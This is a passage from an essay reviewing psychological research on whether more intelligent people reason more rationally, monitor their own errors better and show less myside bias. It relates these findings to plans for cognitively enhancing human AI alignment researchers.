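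The .54 is based on only three of the four rationality tests. On the fourth, a base-rate problem like the one about the virus, people who did better on everything else gave answers further from the correct one. Stanovich and West found the same thing in 1998. Burgoyne and colleagues left this test out because they could not have interpreted a rationality factor that included it. That was reasonable, but if people who do better on three tests do worse on the fourth, the tests may not measure a single ability. The factor based on the other three mostly reflects skill with probability. It explained 74% of the differences on the conjunction problems but only 11% on the Wason task, the test most like testing a scientific hypothesis.

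### Holding back the first answer

Burgoyne and colleagues also measured attention control, the ability to keep to a goal despite distractions, which may partly explain why intelligence and rationality go together. In one test, an asterisk flashes on one side of the screen and participants have to look at the opposite side, where a letter appears for a tenth of a second. They miss the letter if they glance at the asterisk.

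Attention control correlated .49 with rationality. Working memory, the ability to keep information in mind while using it, correlated .44, but almost all of that disappeared after adjusting for attention control. The same adjustment reduced the correlation for fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, from .56 to .32. So intelligent people seem to do better on these problems partly because they can hold back their first answer, and partly for some other reason, perhaps because they can think of alternatives.

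At first, attention control and fluid intelligence were so closely related (.93) that the researchers could not separate them statistically. They had to drop one of their four attention tests to do so, so it isn't certain how much of the effect is due to each.

Being able to resist a tempting answer is also different from being inclined to, and Stanovich thinks intelligence tests fail to measure the inclination. Attempts to measure it directly have found little. In a 2008 study that Burgoyne and colleagues cite, questionnaires about thinking dispositions explained only 3% of the differences in rationality beyond what scores on the SAT, the American college entrance test, already explained. People may judge their own open-mindedness poorly, in which case a questionnaire would miss much of it.

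### Twenty tests instead of one

Stanovich, West and their colleague Maggie Toplak later built a much larger test with 20 parts, the Comprehensive Assessment of Rational Thinking, and presented it in their book *The Rationality Quotient*. In their data, scores on the full test had a correlation of .695 with scores on a short set of verbal tests (analogies, antonyms and a word checklist). This is stronger than the small-to-medium correlation between intelligence and rationality that Stanovich had claimed earlier and that Makay (2019) repeats in *Book Review: The Rationality Quotient*.

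The psychologist Stuart Ritchie was delighted by this figure. The book's data, argues Ritchie (2017), in his *Review of: The Rationality Quotient*, refute its claim that intelligence tests ignore rationality. He expected the correlation to be higher still with a fuller IQ test and a method that removed the noise. (He also wrote that the two measures share over two thirds of their variance. That is a slip, since .695 squared is 48%, as he says in the same sentence.)

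Ritchie's more serious complaint was that the authors declined to ask whether their test predicts anything that an IQ test does not. Without such evidence, the test may just measure intelligence under a new name. Another test does have some evidence of this kind. According to Burgoyne and colleagues, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues found in 2007 that people with poor decision-making skills reported more bad outcomes in life, even after the researchers controlled for fluid intelligence. Despite his criticism, Ritchie thinks smart people can still do stupid things.

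Adding up many tests can produce the jump from .30 to .695, even if no single test becomes a better measure of intelligence. Each rationality problem reflects a little general ability and a lot that is specific to that problem, and the specific parts tend to cancel out in a total. Suppose that each of 20 tests correlates .30 with IQ. If the tests correlate .15 with one another, their total will correlate .68 with IQ. If they correlate .24 with one another, the average that Burgoyne and colleagues found among their four tests, the total will correlate .57.

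IQ's correlation with the whole test is the better guide to how well IQ predicts the quality of a person's judgement over hundreds of decisions. Its correlation with single tasks is closer to how well it predicts whether someone will make a particular error on a particular day, though test noise makes that correlation too low. Both matter for Yudkowsky and Soares's plan, because they want researchers who make very few serious mistakes over years of work and also think that one mistake at the wrong moment could kill everyone.

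The studies also differ in the range of people tested and in how their tests draw on knowledge, and both differences affect the correlations. A narrower range of intelligence alone would reduce a correlation of .54 in the general population to about .39 among students whose intelligence varies only two-thirds as much. As for knowledge, Stanovich and West wanted their test to cover things people learn, such as financial literacy and scientific reasoning. The verbal tests that gave .695 depend heavily on vocabulary, which is also learned, so a good education could raise both scores.

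### Is rationality just intelligence?

Timothy Bates, a psychologist at the University of Edinburgh, thinks even .695 is too low. He studied 1,570 people from a long-running study of twins in Brisbane (Dolan, 2025, *Twin study suggests rationality and intelligence share the same genetic roots*). They took the Cognitive Reflection Test and tests of vocabulary, numerical reasoning and finding patterns in letters and numbers.

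Bates tested whether rationality is separate from intelligence, partly overlaps with it, or lies entirely within it, according to RiotIQ's *Cognitive rationality is heritable and lies under general cognitive ability*, a forum summary with the same title as his paper. The last account fitted the scores best, and adding a separate rationality factor did not explain them any better. Bates told Dolan that irrationality is "one of the best IQ tests available".

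Bates also used the twins to study the influence of genes. Identical twins share nearly all their genes and fraternal twins about half, so if identical twins are more alike on a trait, genes probably influence it. Bates found that genes strongly influenced both sets of scores, and he attributed much of the correlation between them to the same genes.

Bates's study is large and its result is clear, but it tested rationality only with the Cognitive Reflection Test. Bates used a few questions of one type, most of them solved by arithmetic, and compared them with a set of tests that included numerical reasoning. A single short test also gives little chance of finding something that different rationality tests have in common, which Burgoyne and colleagues found using three such tests. Bates's result therefore doesn't show that intelligence accounts for performance on the Wason task or base-rate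 problems, let alone the inclination to question one's own plans.

Other evidence suggests that the Cognitive Reflection Test measures more than mathematical ability. *Cognitive reflection is a distinct and measurable trait* (Meyer, Attali and colleagues, 2024) reports an adversarial collaboration, in which researchers who disagree design a study together. Frederick, who invented the test, took part. The researchers compared eight reflection questions with eight mathematics questions that were about as hard but had no tempting wrong answer. The reflection questions better predicted people's beliefs, preferences and judgements. The researchers traced the whole advantage to reflection itself, and showed that questions without mathematics can measure it.

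The two findings can both be true. Meyer and colleagues compared reflection with mathematical skill, and an IQ test covers more than mathematical skill. Also, a test can measure mostly general intelligence while the small remainder of what it measures still helps predict how people think. Bates has good evidence that the remainder is small, but it may still be important, particularly for a job in which one unexamined assumption could undo everything else.

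It is also unclear whether people who do well on the test stop and think more than others. *Cognitive Reflection Enhances Rationality Without Changing the Underlying Cognitive Processes* compared high and low scorers on problems not designed to mislead. The high scorers made more rational choices, but they took no longer and seemed to use the same mental processes, only more consistently. Similarly, in a 2018 study by Thompson and others, cited by Burgoyne and colleagues, people with higher cognitive ability more often gave the right answer straight away. This may be because they have practised this kind of reasoning until it comes naturally.

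### What the correlations mean for one person

Suppose intelligence and rationality both follow a bell curve and have a straight-line relationship with correlation *r*. A person with an IQ of 130 is two standard deviations above average in intelligence, so her expected rationality is 2*r* standard deviations above average. People at her IQ vary around that point with a standard deviation of √(1 − *r*²).

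If the correlation is .54, people with an IQ of 130 score on average 1.08 standard deviations above the population average in rational thinking, with a spread of 0.84 around that score. The population average is about 1.28 times that spread below their average, so 10% of them score below the population average. The table shows the same calculation for correlations of .30 (a typical single task), .54 (the estimate of Burgoyne and colleagues) and .695 (the full rationality test).

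| Correlation | People at IQ 130 who are below average in rationality | Chance that someone at IQ 130 is more rational than someone at IQ 100 | People at IQ 130 who are in the top 2.3% for rationality |
|---|---|---|---|
| .30 | 26% | 67% | 7% |
| .54 | 10% | 82% | 14% |
| .695 | 3% | 91% | 20% |

An IQ of 130 is in the top 2.3%, so even on the most favourable of these figures, four out of five people at that level rank lower in rationality than in intelligence. Muehlhauser complained in 2013 about clever people who reasoned badly, and he could easily have met plenty of them even if the correlation isn't weak. But if the correlation is .54 or more, at least nine in ten people at IQ 130 are more rational than the average person.

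These percentages are rough. The .30 comes from a noisy test of one skill, so some of the 26% are people who did worse than they usually would. The .54 is an estimate of the correlation between scores on tests without any noise, and no real test is free of it. In the model, the relationship is also the same at every level of intelligence, which is doubtful for scores above about 140, the ones that matter most to the argument for enhancement.

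Even a moderate correlation is useful for choosing people, though. An organisation with a hundred candidates whose IQs were 130 could also give them rationality tests and hire the 14 who scored highest, rather than rely on intelligent people having good judgement.

### What raising someone's IQ would do

All these figures come from comparing different people, not from raising the intelligence of the same person, as enhancement would. If the .54 correlation were entirely an effect of intelligence on rationality, a gain of 15 IQ points would raise rationality by about half a standard deviation, or 8 points on a scale like that of IQ. But some of the correlation may have other causes. For example, some families or good schools may teach children both vocabulary and probability. In that case, the gain in rationality would be less than 8 points.

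Bates's twin study weakens that explanation, since much of the overlap between the twins' IQ and rational thinking scores seems to be genetic. But genes could produce the overlap in more than one way. Some might raise intelligence, which then improves judgement. Others might separately make a child quicker at finding patterns and more patient. A drug that only made people quicker at finding patterns would improve their judgement only in the first case, and the twins' scores could look the same in both.

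It also matters which mental ability a treatment improves. In the study by Burgoyne and colleagues, working memory predicted rationality only because people with good working memory also had good attention control. The researchers want to see this pattern replicated, but if it reflects cause and effect, a treatment that improved working memory but not attention control might raise IQ scores without making people less likely to answer "10 cents" to the bat-and-ball problem.

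Intelligent adults probably score well on rationality tests partly because they have had decades to learn about probability and to find out that their first answer is sometimes wrong. A child born after embryo selection would have the same chance to learn. An adult who gained 15 IQ points from brain surgery would not immediately know more about base rates, though he might learn about them faster if he were inclined to.

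## Are more intelligent people better at knowing when they are wrong?

A test of rational thinking counts right answers, so it doesn't show whether someone who wrongly answered "10 cents" to the bat-and-ball problem suspected a mistake. Such doubt could be very useful in alignment research, because a researcher who doubts a flawed design can hold it back even if she can't say what is wrong with it.

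Psychologists study whether people know when they are wrong by asking them, after each answer, how confident they are. *How to measure metacognition* (Fleming and Lau, 2014) explains that the results are easy to misread because being "good at judging herself" can mean several things. Bias is a person's overall level of confidence, whether she is right or wrong. Sensitivity is how well her confidence separates her right answers from her wrong ones. Efficiency is her sensitivity given how well she does the task.

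### Two people with the same score

Suppose Ines and Karl each answer 100 two-choice questions, and each gets 70 right. Ines says she is 95% sure of half her answers and 75% sure of the rest. Karl says he is 80% sure of half his answers and 60% sure of the rest.

| | Ines | Karl |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers among the 50 given with more confidence | 40 | 35 |
| Right answers among the 50 given with less confidence | 30 | 35 |
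| Average confidence | 85% | 70% |
| Overconfidence | 15 points | none |
| Share of right answers given with more confidence | 57% | 50% |
| Share of wrong answers given with more confidence | 33% | 50% |

Karl's average confidence matches his score exactly, but he is right just as often when he says 60% as when he says 80%, so his confidence doesn't help us tell which of his answers are more likely to be right. Ines's confidence is more useful, even though she is too sure of herself throughout, because anyone who knows this can subtract 15 points to get a good estimate of how likely she is to be right.

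A simple correlation between confidence and being right can be a misleading measure of whether people know when they are wrong. Fleming and Lau give the example of someone so modest that he rates every answer "low confidence". His correlation would be poor even if he privately knew which answers were wrong. They recommend measures that remove the effect of such bias.

Calculating efficiency takes a little more mathematics. On a task such as saying which of two circles contains more dots, psychologists measure performance with *d*′, which is *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*). *H* is how often the person says "left" when the left circle has more dots, *F* is how often she says "left" when it doesn't, and *z* converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. If Ines and Karl are each right 70% of the time, whichever circle has more dots, then *H* is 70%, *F* is 30% and *d*′ is 0.52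 − (−0.52), or about 1.05.

The next step is to work out what *d*′ would produce the person's actual confidence ratings if she used all her evidence when making them. That number is meta-*d*′, and efficiency is meta-*d*′/*d*′. A value of 0.7 means that 30% of the evidence behind the decision is lost by the time she rates her confidence. Ines scores close to 1 and Karl scores 0. We can't tell from the ratio why evidence was lost, and someone who uses the confidence scale differently from one question to the next also gets a low score.

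The correction for performance matters because people spot their errors more easily on tasks they are good at. In the simplest bell-curve model, a person with perfect efficiency who marks half her answers as doubtful will catch about two-thirds of her errors if she gets 70% of the answers right, and about 95% if she gets 90% right. She catches a larger share at 90% because she has better evidence and her mistakes fall mostly among the close calls, even though her self-monitoring is no better.

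Greater intelligence could help researchers notice their mistakes by raising their metacognitive efficiency. It could also make them better at the work, which would make their doubts more accurate even if their efficiency stayed the same. A study that finds no correlation between IQ and efficiency counts against only the first possibility.

Efficiency can be very valuable even when nobody's judgement improves. The team that reviewed 1,000 designs for an aligned AI accepted 45 sound ones and 190 flawed ones. If the team's confidence used all the evidence behind its decisions, and it built only the 29 designs it was surest of, about 20 of them would be sound under the same bell-curve assumptions. That would raise the share of sound designs from 19% to 70%, but the team would discard more than half of the sound designs it had accepted. If a team with Karl's kind of confidence built its favourite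 29, only five or six would be sound, which is no better than the share among all the designs it accepted.

### What the broad reviews find

Educational psychologists use "metacognition" for a wider set of habits, such as planning how to study and checking whether one has understood a page. Ohtani and Hisasaka pooled 149 samples from 118 articles in a 2018 meta-analysis, a statistical summary of earlier studies. Metacognition correlated only weakly with intelligence, and the strength of the correlation depended on how researchers had measured metacognition. Metacognition also predicted academic performance after Ohtani and Hisasaka adjusted for intelligence, so it is at least partly distinct from intelligence.

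How metacognition is measured makes a large difference to how well it predicts academic performance. *Performance-based metacognitive tests versus self-report* quotes a correlation of .53 with academic performance (95% confidence interval .45 to .61), from the same meta-analysis, for tests that require people to demonstrate their metacognition. This figure does not measure the link with intelligence. Questionnaires, which ask people to describe their own habits, predict academic performance less well.

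These questionnaires have the same weakness as those about open-mindedness. *Survey measures of metacognitive monitoring are often false* reports that earlier research found at best a small positive correlation between questionnaires and measures taken while people work on a task. A weak link between IQ and a questionnaire is therefore weak evidence about whether intelligent people catch their errors.

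Studies of gifted children are consistent with the overall result. Some psychologists have treated metacognition as part of general intelligence, and others as a separate ability. *Metacognitive monitoring and metacognitive strategies of gifted and average children* favours a middle position, that the two overlap but are only weakly to moderately correlated. Many gifted children could therefore still be poor at monitoring their own thinking.

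### Is efficiency one ability?

If people's efficiency at judging dots were unrelated to their efficiency at judging memories, neither would be likely to carry over to judging AI designs. Most early studies found no significant correlation between tasks, but they typically tested only 23 to 52 people.

*Is There a G Factor for Metacognition?* (Mazancieux, Fleming and colleagues, 2020) tested 181 young adults in Grenoble. The participants remembered pairs of words, answered general-knowledge questions, said which of two circles had more dots, and added up the numbers in strings such as 7A5N2 while keeping the letters in order. Each task had 40 questions with two options, and participants rated their confidence from 0 to 100% after every answer.

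People who were confident on one task tended to be confident on the others (correlations of .19 to .39). Efficiency was also correlated across tasks (.28 to .69), and five of the six correlations were clearly above zero. The largest was between the general knowledge and dots tasks. Skill at one of these was unrelated to skill at the other (−.08), so the shared efficiency can't have come from some people being good at both.

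These figures depend heavily on the statistical method. Forty questions is very few for estimating one person's efficiency, so the researchers used a model that estimates everyone's scores together and uses the group's data to make each person's estimate more stable. When they calculated each person's efficiency separately, the correlations fell to between .05 and .25, and only two remained significant. In simulations with 40 questions, the group model came closer to the true correlations, which is a good reason to prefer it. But the researchers chose this analysis after collecting their data, instead of the one they had registered in advance, and they want to see the result repeated with more questions per task.

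Smaller studies found similar correlations. *Metacognitive Ability and the Precision of Confidence* reports a correlation of .37 between a memory task and a task in which the rewarded choice changes. Palmer, David and Fleming (2014), in *Effects of age on metacognitive efficiency*, found a correlation of .40 between perception and memory among 32 people, but it fell to .25 and was no longer significant when they removed two outliers. Efficiency seems to be partly general. Mazancieux and colleagues estimate that what is common to two tasks explains between 7% and 48% of the differences between people.

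They also guess that the common part might be skill at reading outside clues to how hard a question is, such as how famous an actor is or how different two circles look. People can adjust their confidence to match these clues, and those who read them well would do so on many tasks. The word-pair task offered fewer such clues, which might explain why efficiency on it had the weakest link with efficiency on the dots task.

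### Does efficiency rise with IQ?

Palmer and colleagues gave an IQ test to some of their participants, who were aged 18 to 84. In the perception task, people said which of two brief displays contained a patch that stood out, and the computer adjusted the contrast so that everyone got about 71% right. IQ correlated at .12 with efficiency on this task and at .11 with efficiency on a memory task. Neither correlation was significant, and Palmer and colleagues cite two earlier studies that found no correlation in younger adults.

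The samples were small, though. With 33 people, a correlation of .12 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −.23 to .45, and the range around .11 with 27 people is similarly wide. A study would need about 540 people to have a good chance of detecting a correlation of .12. These results therefore make a very strong link unlikely but can't rule out a correlation of .4, which would be large enough to matter.

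Other findings are also mostly null. *Metacognitive Ability and the Precision of Confidence* found that metacognitive ability was unrelated to success on either task (−.03 and .06). *Students With High Metacognition Are Favourable Towards Individualism When Anxious* reports no relationship between students' problem solving and either their efficiency or their answers to a questionnaire about metacognition. Neither is quite a test of IQ. The one hint of a positive link comes from the London data, where people who scored better on a standard memory test were also more efficient at judging their memories (.37 to .59), but not at judging what they saw. This result comes from fewer than 30 people and may not hold up. If it does, it would suggest that insight comes with skill in a particular area rather than with general intelligence.

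Present evidence gives little reason to expect that raising IQ by 15 points would improve efficiency much. Enhancement is more likely to help indirectly, as described earlier, because people who are better at the work have better evidence about where they went wrong.

That hope depends on the smarter researchers being at least somewhat good at the work. Fleming and Lau point out that someone who answers entirely by chance can't tell her right answers from her wrong ones, because the right ones are flukes. If enhanced researchers were still guessing about whether a design for a superintelligent AI would be safe, they couldn't pick out their good guesses, however well they understood their own minds. At best they could be calibrated, by admitting that they were guessing.

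People sometimes know more about their errors than their first answers suggest. Palmer and colleagues note that efficiency can exceed 1, for example when someone has to answer in a hurry and realises a moment later that the answer was wrong. Researchers have months to reconsider a design, so a two-second task may underestimate how well they can notice their errors. But the extra time helps only if they find new evidence or arguments.

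### How well do people know their own intelligence?

People could also use an accurate view of their abilities to decide which problems to leave alone. *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall* (2024) combines 115 samples, totaling 36,833 people who estimated their own intelligence and took a standard test. The correlation between estimated and measured intelligence was .30. It was higher for numerical ability than for general, verbal or spatial ability, and higher among students than in general samples. The order of the estimate and the test made no difference.

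The correlation is weak partly because the measurements are noisy. *You (don't) know best what you can do* (Patzl, 2021), an earlier version of the analysis, found that correcting for this noise raised the correlation from .31 to .39, which is still modest. If intelligence and self-estimates both follow a bell curve, the more intelligent of two randomly chosen people also gives the higher self-estimate about 60% of the time at a correlation of .30, and about 63% of the time at .39.

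None of this shows that intelligent people judge themselves better. Suppose self-estimates have the same average and spread as IQ and a correlation of .30 with it. People with an IQ of 130 will put themselves at 109 on average, and people with an IQ of 70 will put themselves at 91, so both groups are wrong by 21 points. If everyone then adds 10 points out of vanity, the first group is wrong by 11 points and the second by 31. The less intelligent group now looks much worse at judging itself, although the correlation between self-estimates and IQ is still .30. Popular claims that incompetent people are the least aware of their incompetence often rest on patterns like this one.

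A research organisation shouldn't let people nominate themselves for the hardest decisions. A test or a record of past judgements would be a better guide to who should make them.

### Guessing how long one will live

The best evidence that intelligence improves people's probability estimates comes from asking them how likely they are to survive to a certain age. In *IQ, Genes, and Miscalibrated Expectations* (2025), Chris Dawson, an economist at the University of Bath, analysed the answers of 3,946 people in a long-running study of over-50s in England. Between 2002 and 2019, interviewers repeatedly asked them how likely they were to reach an age such as 75 or 85. Dawson compared each answer with the official life tables, which give the chance that someone of a given age and sex will survive that long, and adjusted for differences in lifestyle, health and how long their parents had lived.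 He measured IQ by combining tests of memory, numeracy, vocabulary and attention.

After these adjustments, people's beliefs differed from the life tables by an average of 18 percentage points. According to University of Bath's *New IQ research shows why smarter people make better decisions* (2025), people in the lowest 2.5% by IQ made errors more than twice as large as those in the top 2.5%. Less intelligent people also gave less consistent answers from one interview to the next. Dawson told Dolan (2025), in *People with higher intelligence make more accurate predictions about their lifespan*, that he had expected them to be too optimistic, but they were wrong in both directions.

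Dolan reports that errors were nearly 20% smaller for each additional standard deviation of IQ. If the average person is off by 18 points, someone with an IQ of 130 would be off by about 12, which is still not precise.

Family background could again explain some of the correlation, so Dawson used a genetic method called Mendelian randomisation. Children inherit one of each parent's two copies of a gene at random, much as patients are randomly assigned to groups in a medical trial. If people with variants that raise IQ also tend to make better forecasts, IQ may be the cause.

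Each genetic variant has a tiny effect, so Dawson used polygenic scores, which predict a trait by adding up the effects of many variants. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that people whose polygenic score is one standard deviation higher have IQs 3 points (0.2 standard deviations) higher and make errors 4% smaller. The estimate would then be 4% divided by 0.2, or errors 20% smaller for each standard deviation of IQ.

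The division is valid only if the variants affect forecasts solely through IQ. Suppose some of them also make people more patient at school, or healthier, and that this accounts for one of the four percentage points. The true effect of IQ is then 15%, and the division has turned a one-point side effect into a five-point error. The less accurately the polygenic score predicts IQ, the more the division magnifies any such side effect.

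There is some reason to suspect that the genetic variants affect forecasting in ways other than through IQ. When Dawson simply compared people's test scores, errors were 7% to 14% smaller for each standard deviation of IQ in most of his checks. The genetic method gave 14% to 21%. The larger figures could be right, because noise in the IQ tests weakens an ordinary comparison and the genetic method avoids this problem. They could also be too large, because the variants help people forecast in other ways. Dawson repeated the analysis with a second polygenic score, for general cognition, and found no sign of conflict between the two. But scores for such similar traits would probably share the same bias, so their agreement is weak reassurance.

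The genetic differences between the people Dawson compared also weren't entirely random. Chance decides which of their parents' genes children get, but Dawson compared people from different families, and parents who pass on variants associated with schooling may also own more books. *Challenging the utility of polygenic scores for social science* argues that such scores routinely mix in the effects of ancestry, family background and the way society treats people with particular inherited traits, so environmental influences are mistaken for genetic ones. Dawson adjusted for ancestry, education, wealth and the parents' schooling and occupation, which helps, but adjustment can only remove measured differences. Comparing siblings would be more convincing, because they get their genes from the same two parents.

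Another worry is that Dawson checked people's answers against a table rather than against how long they lived. Someone who knows something about their heart that no survey records should disagree with the table. *Who can predict their own demise?* compared forecasts with actual survival, using an American survey that asked people for their chance of living to 75. People who gave themselves better odds were more likely to survive, but the forecasts as a whole had larger errors than if everyone had answered 50%.

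That can happen because of how such forecasts are usually scored. The forecaster's penalty is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The penalty for saying 50% is always 0.25. The penalty for saying 90% is only 0.01 if the person survives but 0.81 if he dies, so a few confident mistakes can cancel the benefit of knowing something. The life tables, using only age and sex, did better than the people themselves. This supports Dawson's choice of benchmark, since most people would have improved their forecasts by moving closer to it.

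Dawson's study is still the strongest evidence here that enhanced researchers would be well calibrated, and it has thousands of participants, while the studies of efficiency have dozens. But it concerns probabilities about the world, not whether people can tell their good reasoning from their bad. Dawson told Dolan that he saw no reason the result shouldn't hold for younger people or other kinds of forecast, but had no evidence that it does.

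### When nobody marks the answers

Forecasting tournaments come closer to professional judgement. In the Good Judgment Project, which competed in a tournament that an American intelligence agency started in 2011, volunteers gave probabilities for political and economic events and were scored once the outcomes were known. Barbara Mellers, Philip Tetlock and their colleagues found that people with higher cognitive ability forecast more accurately, even among volunteers who were mostly brighter than average. Open-minded people also did better, as did those who knew more about politics, had some training in probability, worked in teams or revised their forecasts often. Some of these other advantages, such as training, are much easier to provide than higher intelligence.

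The tournament also gave forecasters prompt feedback on their judgment, which alignment researchers mostly lack. A forecaster who says 90% too readily finds out within months and can lower her numbers. Alignment researchers may not learn whether a design is safe until the decisive attempt.

The team in the earlier example can pick out its 29 surest designs just by ranking its own judgements. But to know whether this selection is strict enough, or whether it should build nothing at all, it has to know how accurate its confidence is. Ines's friends could subtract 15 points from her estimates only because they had seen her marks. Without similar feedback, a team might believe that its favourite designs are 99% likely to work when the true figure is 70%.

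Intelligence can improve people's judgment even without feedback. In the survival forecasts, nobody could learn from experience how long they would live, yet the more intelligent participants still gave better answers, presumably because they made better use of what they knew about other people's lives and deaths. Intelligent researchers might likewise learn from the record of other difficult engineering projects and give a new design the low odds of success that most such projects had at the start.

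But the English pensioners were forecasting something that had already happened to millions of people, and there is no comparable record for superintelligent AI. The clues people normally use to judge how hard a question is may also be missing. If Mazancieux and colleagues are right that good self-monitors rely on such clues, a researcher who is excellent at sensing her errors in mathematics, where she has checked thousands of proofs, could be much worse at sensing her errors about a kind of system that nobody has built.

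## Does high intelligence stop people from defending what they already believe?

The people who judge a design for an aligned AI will rarely be neutral about it. A researcher may have spent six years on its method, and an engineer may hold shares in the company that wants to launch it. Both have to assess evidence against something they want to be true, and if they are brilliant, they will also be good at finding fault with that evidence.

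Myside bias is psychologists' term for this tendency to produce and judge evidence in favour of one's existing beliefs. The engineer with the falling shares showed it when he found flaws only in the reports that contradicted his view.

### How psychologists measure it

One way to test this is to ask people for all the arguments they can think of on both sides of a disputed question, then count the arguments for each side. People tend to list more for their own side.

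Another test is to have people rate arguments somebody else wrote. In *Susceptibility to poor arguments*, Marin, Lindeman and Svedholm-Häkkinen (2024) gave 1,325 Finns 50 bad arguments about five issues, including euthanasia and nuclear power. Half the arguments on each issue supported one side and half the other, and both halves used the same fallacies, such as attacking an opponent's character. They asked people to judge only how well each argument was justified, from 1 (very poorly) to 5 (very well). On average, people rated arguments for their own side 2.63 and arguments for the other side 1.98.

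Hubeny, Nahon and colleagues (2025), in *Who Falls for Misinformation and Why?*, separated myside bias from an inability to tell true from false. They asked 274 Americans whether each of 80 political headlines was true. Forty headlines favoured the Democrats and forty favoured the Republicans, and half of each set were true. Suppose a Democrat accepts 12 of the true headlines and 8 of the false ones that favour her party, but only 7 of the true and 4 of the false ones that favour the Republicans. She tells true from false about equally well in both sets, but she is harder to convince when a headline favours the Republicans.

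Her threshold for accepting headlines is *c* = −½[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)], where *H* is the share of true headlines she accepts, *F* is the share of false ones she accepts, and *z* again converts a share into standard deviations. The threshold is 0 for the headlines she likes and 0.61 for the others. The difference, 0.61, is her myside bias. The study's average was 0.66.

With a bias of that size, the team that accepted 45 sound designs and 190 flawed ones would do much worse. If the designs were its own and it lowered its threshold by 0.66, it would accept 49 sound ones and 407 flawed ones. The share of accepted designs that were sound would fall from 19% to 11%.

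### Does it fall as intelligence rises?

Stanovich and Toplak (2023), in *Actively Open-Minded Thinking and Its Measurement*, conclude from their own and others' experiments that myside bias, the tendency to defend what one already believes, is independent of both intelligence and education. More intelligent people are less prone to almost every other bias that Stanovich's group has studied.

Open-mindedness, as questionnaires measure it, doesn't predict myside bias either. Stanovich and Toplak's questionnaire asks, for example, whether people should take account of evidence against their opinions. Scores on it correlated with all 20 parts of their rationality test, and for 17 parts they improved on predictions from cognitive ability alone. But in study after study the scores failed to predict myside bias, even though avoiding that bias is close to the definition of open-mindedness.

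This may be because it is easy to agree that people should change their minds. Stanovich and Toplak suspect that many people who agree are thinking of preferences like Pepsi over Coke. They doubt that someone who voted against Donald Trump in 2020 would agree as readily if the question were about that vote. An AI company could learn little from such a questionnaire about whether an applicant would give up her favourite safety method.

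Stanovich and Toplak also report that people who are very biased on one issue are often not very biased on another, while some beliefs reliably produce more bias than others. They think the bias is strongest for convictions, which are beliefs that people care about and that facts alone can't settle. Someone told that roses on another planet were always brown would simply believe it, but he would start to argue if told that left-handed people there were morally inferior. If the bias depends this much on the belief, no general trait could predict it very well, and a researcher who is fair-minded about taxes may still be unfair to critics of her own work.

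Hubeny and colleagues tested 15 traits, including self-esteem, narcissism and intellectual humility, and expected ten of them to predict myside bias. None did so reliably across both the study of political headlines and a second study, in which 222 people, mostly British, judged statements about COVID-19 vaccines.

None of the 15 measures was an IQ test. The closest was a set of seven reflection questions like the bat-and-ball problem. In both studies, people who did better on these questions were better at telling true from false (correlations of .30 and .32). But there was no sign that they treated the two sides more evenly. Their scores correlated with myside bias at .11 in the first study and −.12 in the second, and neither figure was clearly different from zero. The samples were too small to rule out a modest benefit, since the vaccine results are compatible with a true correlation of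 about −.25.

The Finnish study was more encouraging. Marin and colleagues combined tests of reflection and scientific reasoning with questionnaires about open-mindedness and trust in gut feelings. People with high combined scores were much less impressed by bad arguments for their own side (a correlation of −.39) but only slightly less impressed by bad arguments for the other side (−.11), so they were less biased. Part of the gap between these correlations may be because almost everyone rated the other side's bad arguments near the bottom of the scale, leaving little room for lower ratings. People's attitudes also explained more of the differences in ratings than the combined score did (21% on average, compared with 7%).

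The two results may differ because the studies used different material. Anyone who looks hard enough can find the flaw in a fallacious argument, but the truth of a headline depends on facts the reader may not know. If intelligence helps mostly with the first kind of problem, a more intelligent researcher would be more likely to admit a gap in her own proof, but might be no fairer about an ambiguous test result.

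### Seeing bias only in other people

People notice this bias in others more readily than in themselves, which psychologists call the bias blind spot. A biased researcher may therefore see no reason to ask somebody else to decide.

In *Bias in bias recognition*, Wang and Jeon (2020) gave 1,014 people 16 everyday situations. In one, a professor has to assess a job candidate she knows and likes who has an average publication record. Half the participants predicted how a professor called Nancy would rate him, and the other half imagined being the professor. On a scale from −4 to +4, where positive numbers mean that earlier opinions sway the judgement, participants rated others 0.26 on average and themselves 0.02. This modest gap was about as large among people with graduate degrees as among those who had only finished high school.

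The gap was largest among people who believed most strongly that myside bias is common. This is a concern for alignment researchers, many of whom have read a good deal about bias and may mainly have learned to spot it in their opponents. In another experiment, the gap disappeared when people made predictions about themselves and others side by side. This is an easy way to correct the blind spot, though it doesn't remove the bias itself.

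In 2012, West, Meserve and Stanovich measured intelligence, which Wang and Jeon did not, and found that more able students had a bias blind spot at least as large as other students'. The more able students may have been partly right to think themselves less biased than others, because able people make some of the classic errors less often, but they would have less reason to think themselves free of myside bias.

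### Do people who are good with numbers argue themselves further apart?

A well-known experiment by the legal scholar Dan Kahan and his colleagues suggested that reasoning ability makes people more partisan. They showed 1,111 people a small table of invented results. *Cognitive support for political partisans’ understanding of policy data* gives a similar example. Among cities with gun control, crime rose in 223 and fell in 75. Among cities without it, crime rose in 107 and fell in 21. People often compare 223 with 107 and wrongly conclude that gun control increases crime. But crime rose in 75% of the cities with gun control and 84% of those without it, so the cities with gun control did better.

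Kahan showed some participants a table of numbers labelled as results for a skin cream, and the more numerate ones read it correctly more often. Others saw the same numbers labelled as results about gun control, arranged so that the correct answer pleased either liberals or conservatives. Numeracy then helped only if the correct answer suited the reader's politics, so liberals and conservatives disagreed most among the most numerate participants. Kahan's explanation was that numerate people looked past the obvious reading only when they disliked it. If alignment researchers did the same, making them more intelligent could make them harder to correct.

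Other researchers have mostly failed to repeat this. *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning* (Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand, 2023) lists one independent replication (in Australia), six failures and three mixed results. For instance, *Reasons and the "Motivated Numeracy Effect"* (Ballarini and Sloman, 2017) found that politics affected people's answers but that numeracy didn't increase the effect. A guest post for the Cultural Cognition Project (2017) discussed whether Ballarini and Sloman's study was a convincing replication, and Kahan's team argued that such studies needed large samples that represent ordinary Americans.

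Stagnaro and colleagues therefore used a representative sample of 2,355 Americans that one of the original researchers had agreed was suitable. They kept the original numbers and tested four topics in addition to gun control, including health care and immigration. People were 9 percentage points more likely to read the table correctly when the answer suited their politics. More numerate people did better, and their advantage was almost exactly the same whether or not the answer suited their politics. On gun control alone, the effect of politics was 19 points among the less numerate half and only 2 points among the more numerate half. That is the opposite of Kahan's result, though the difference could be due to chance.

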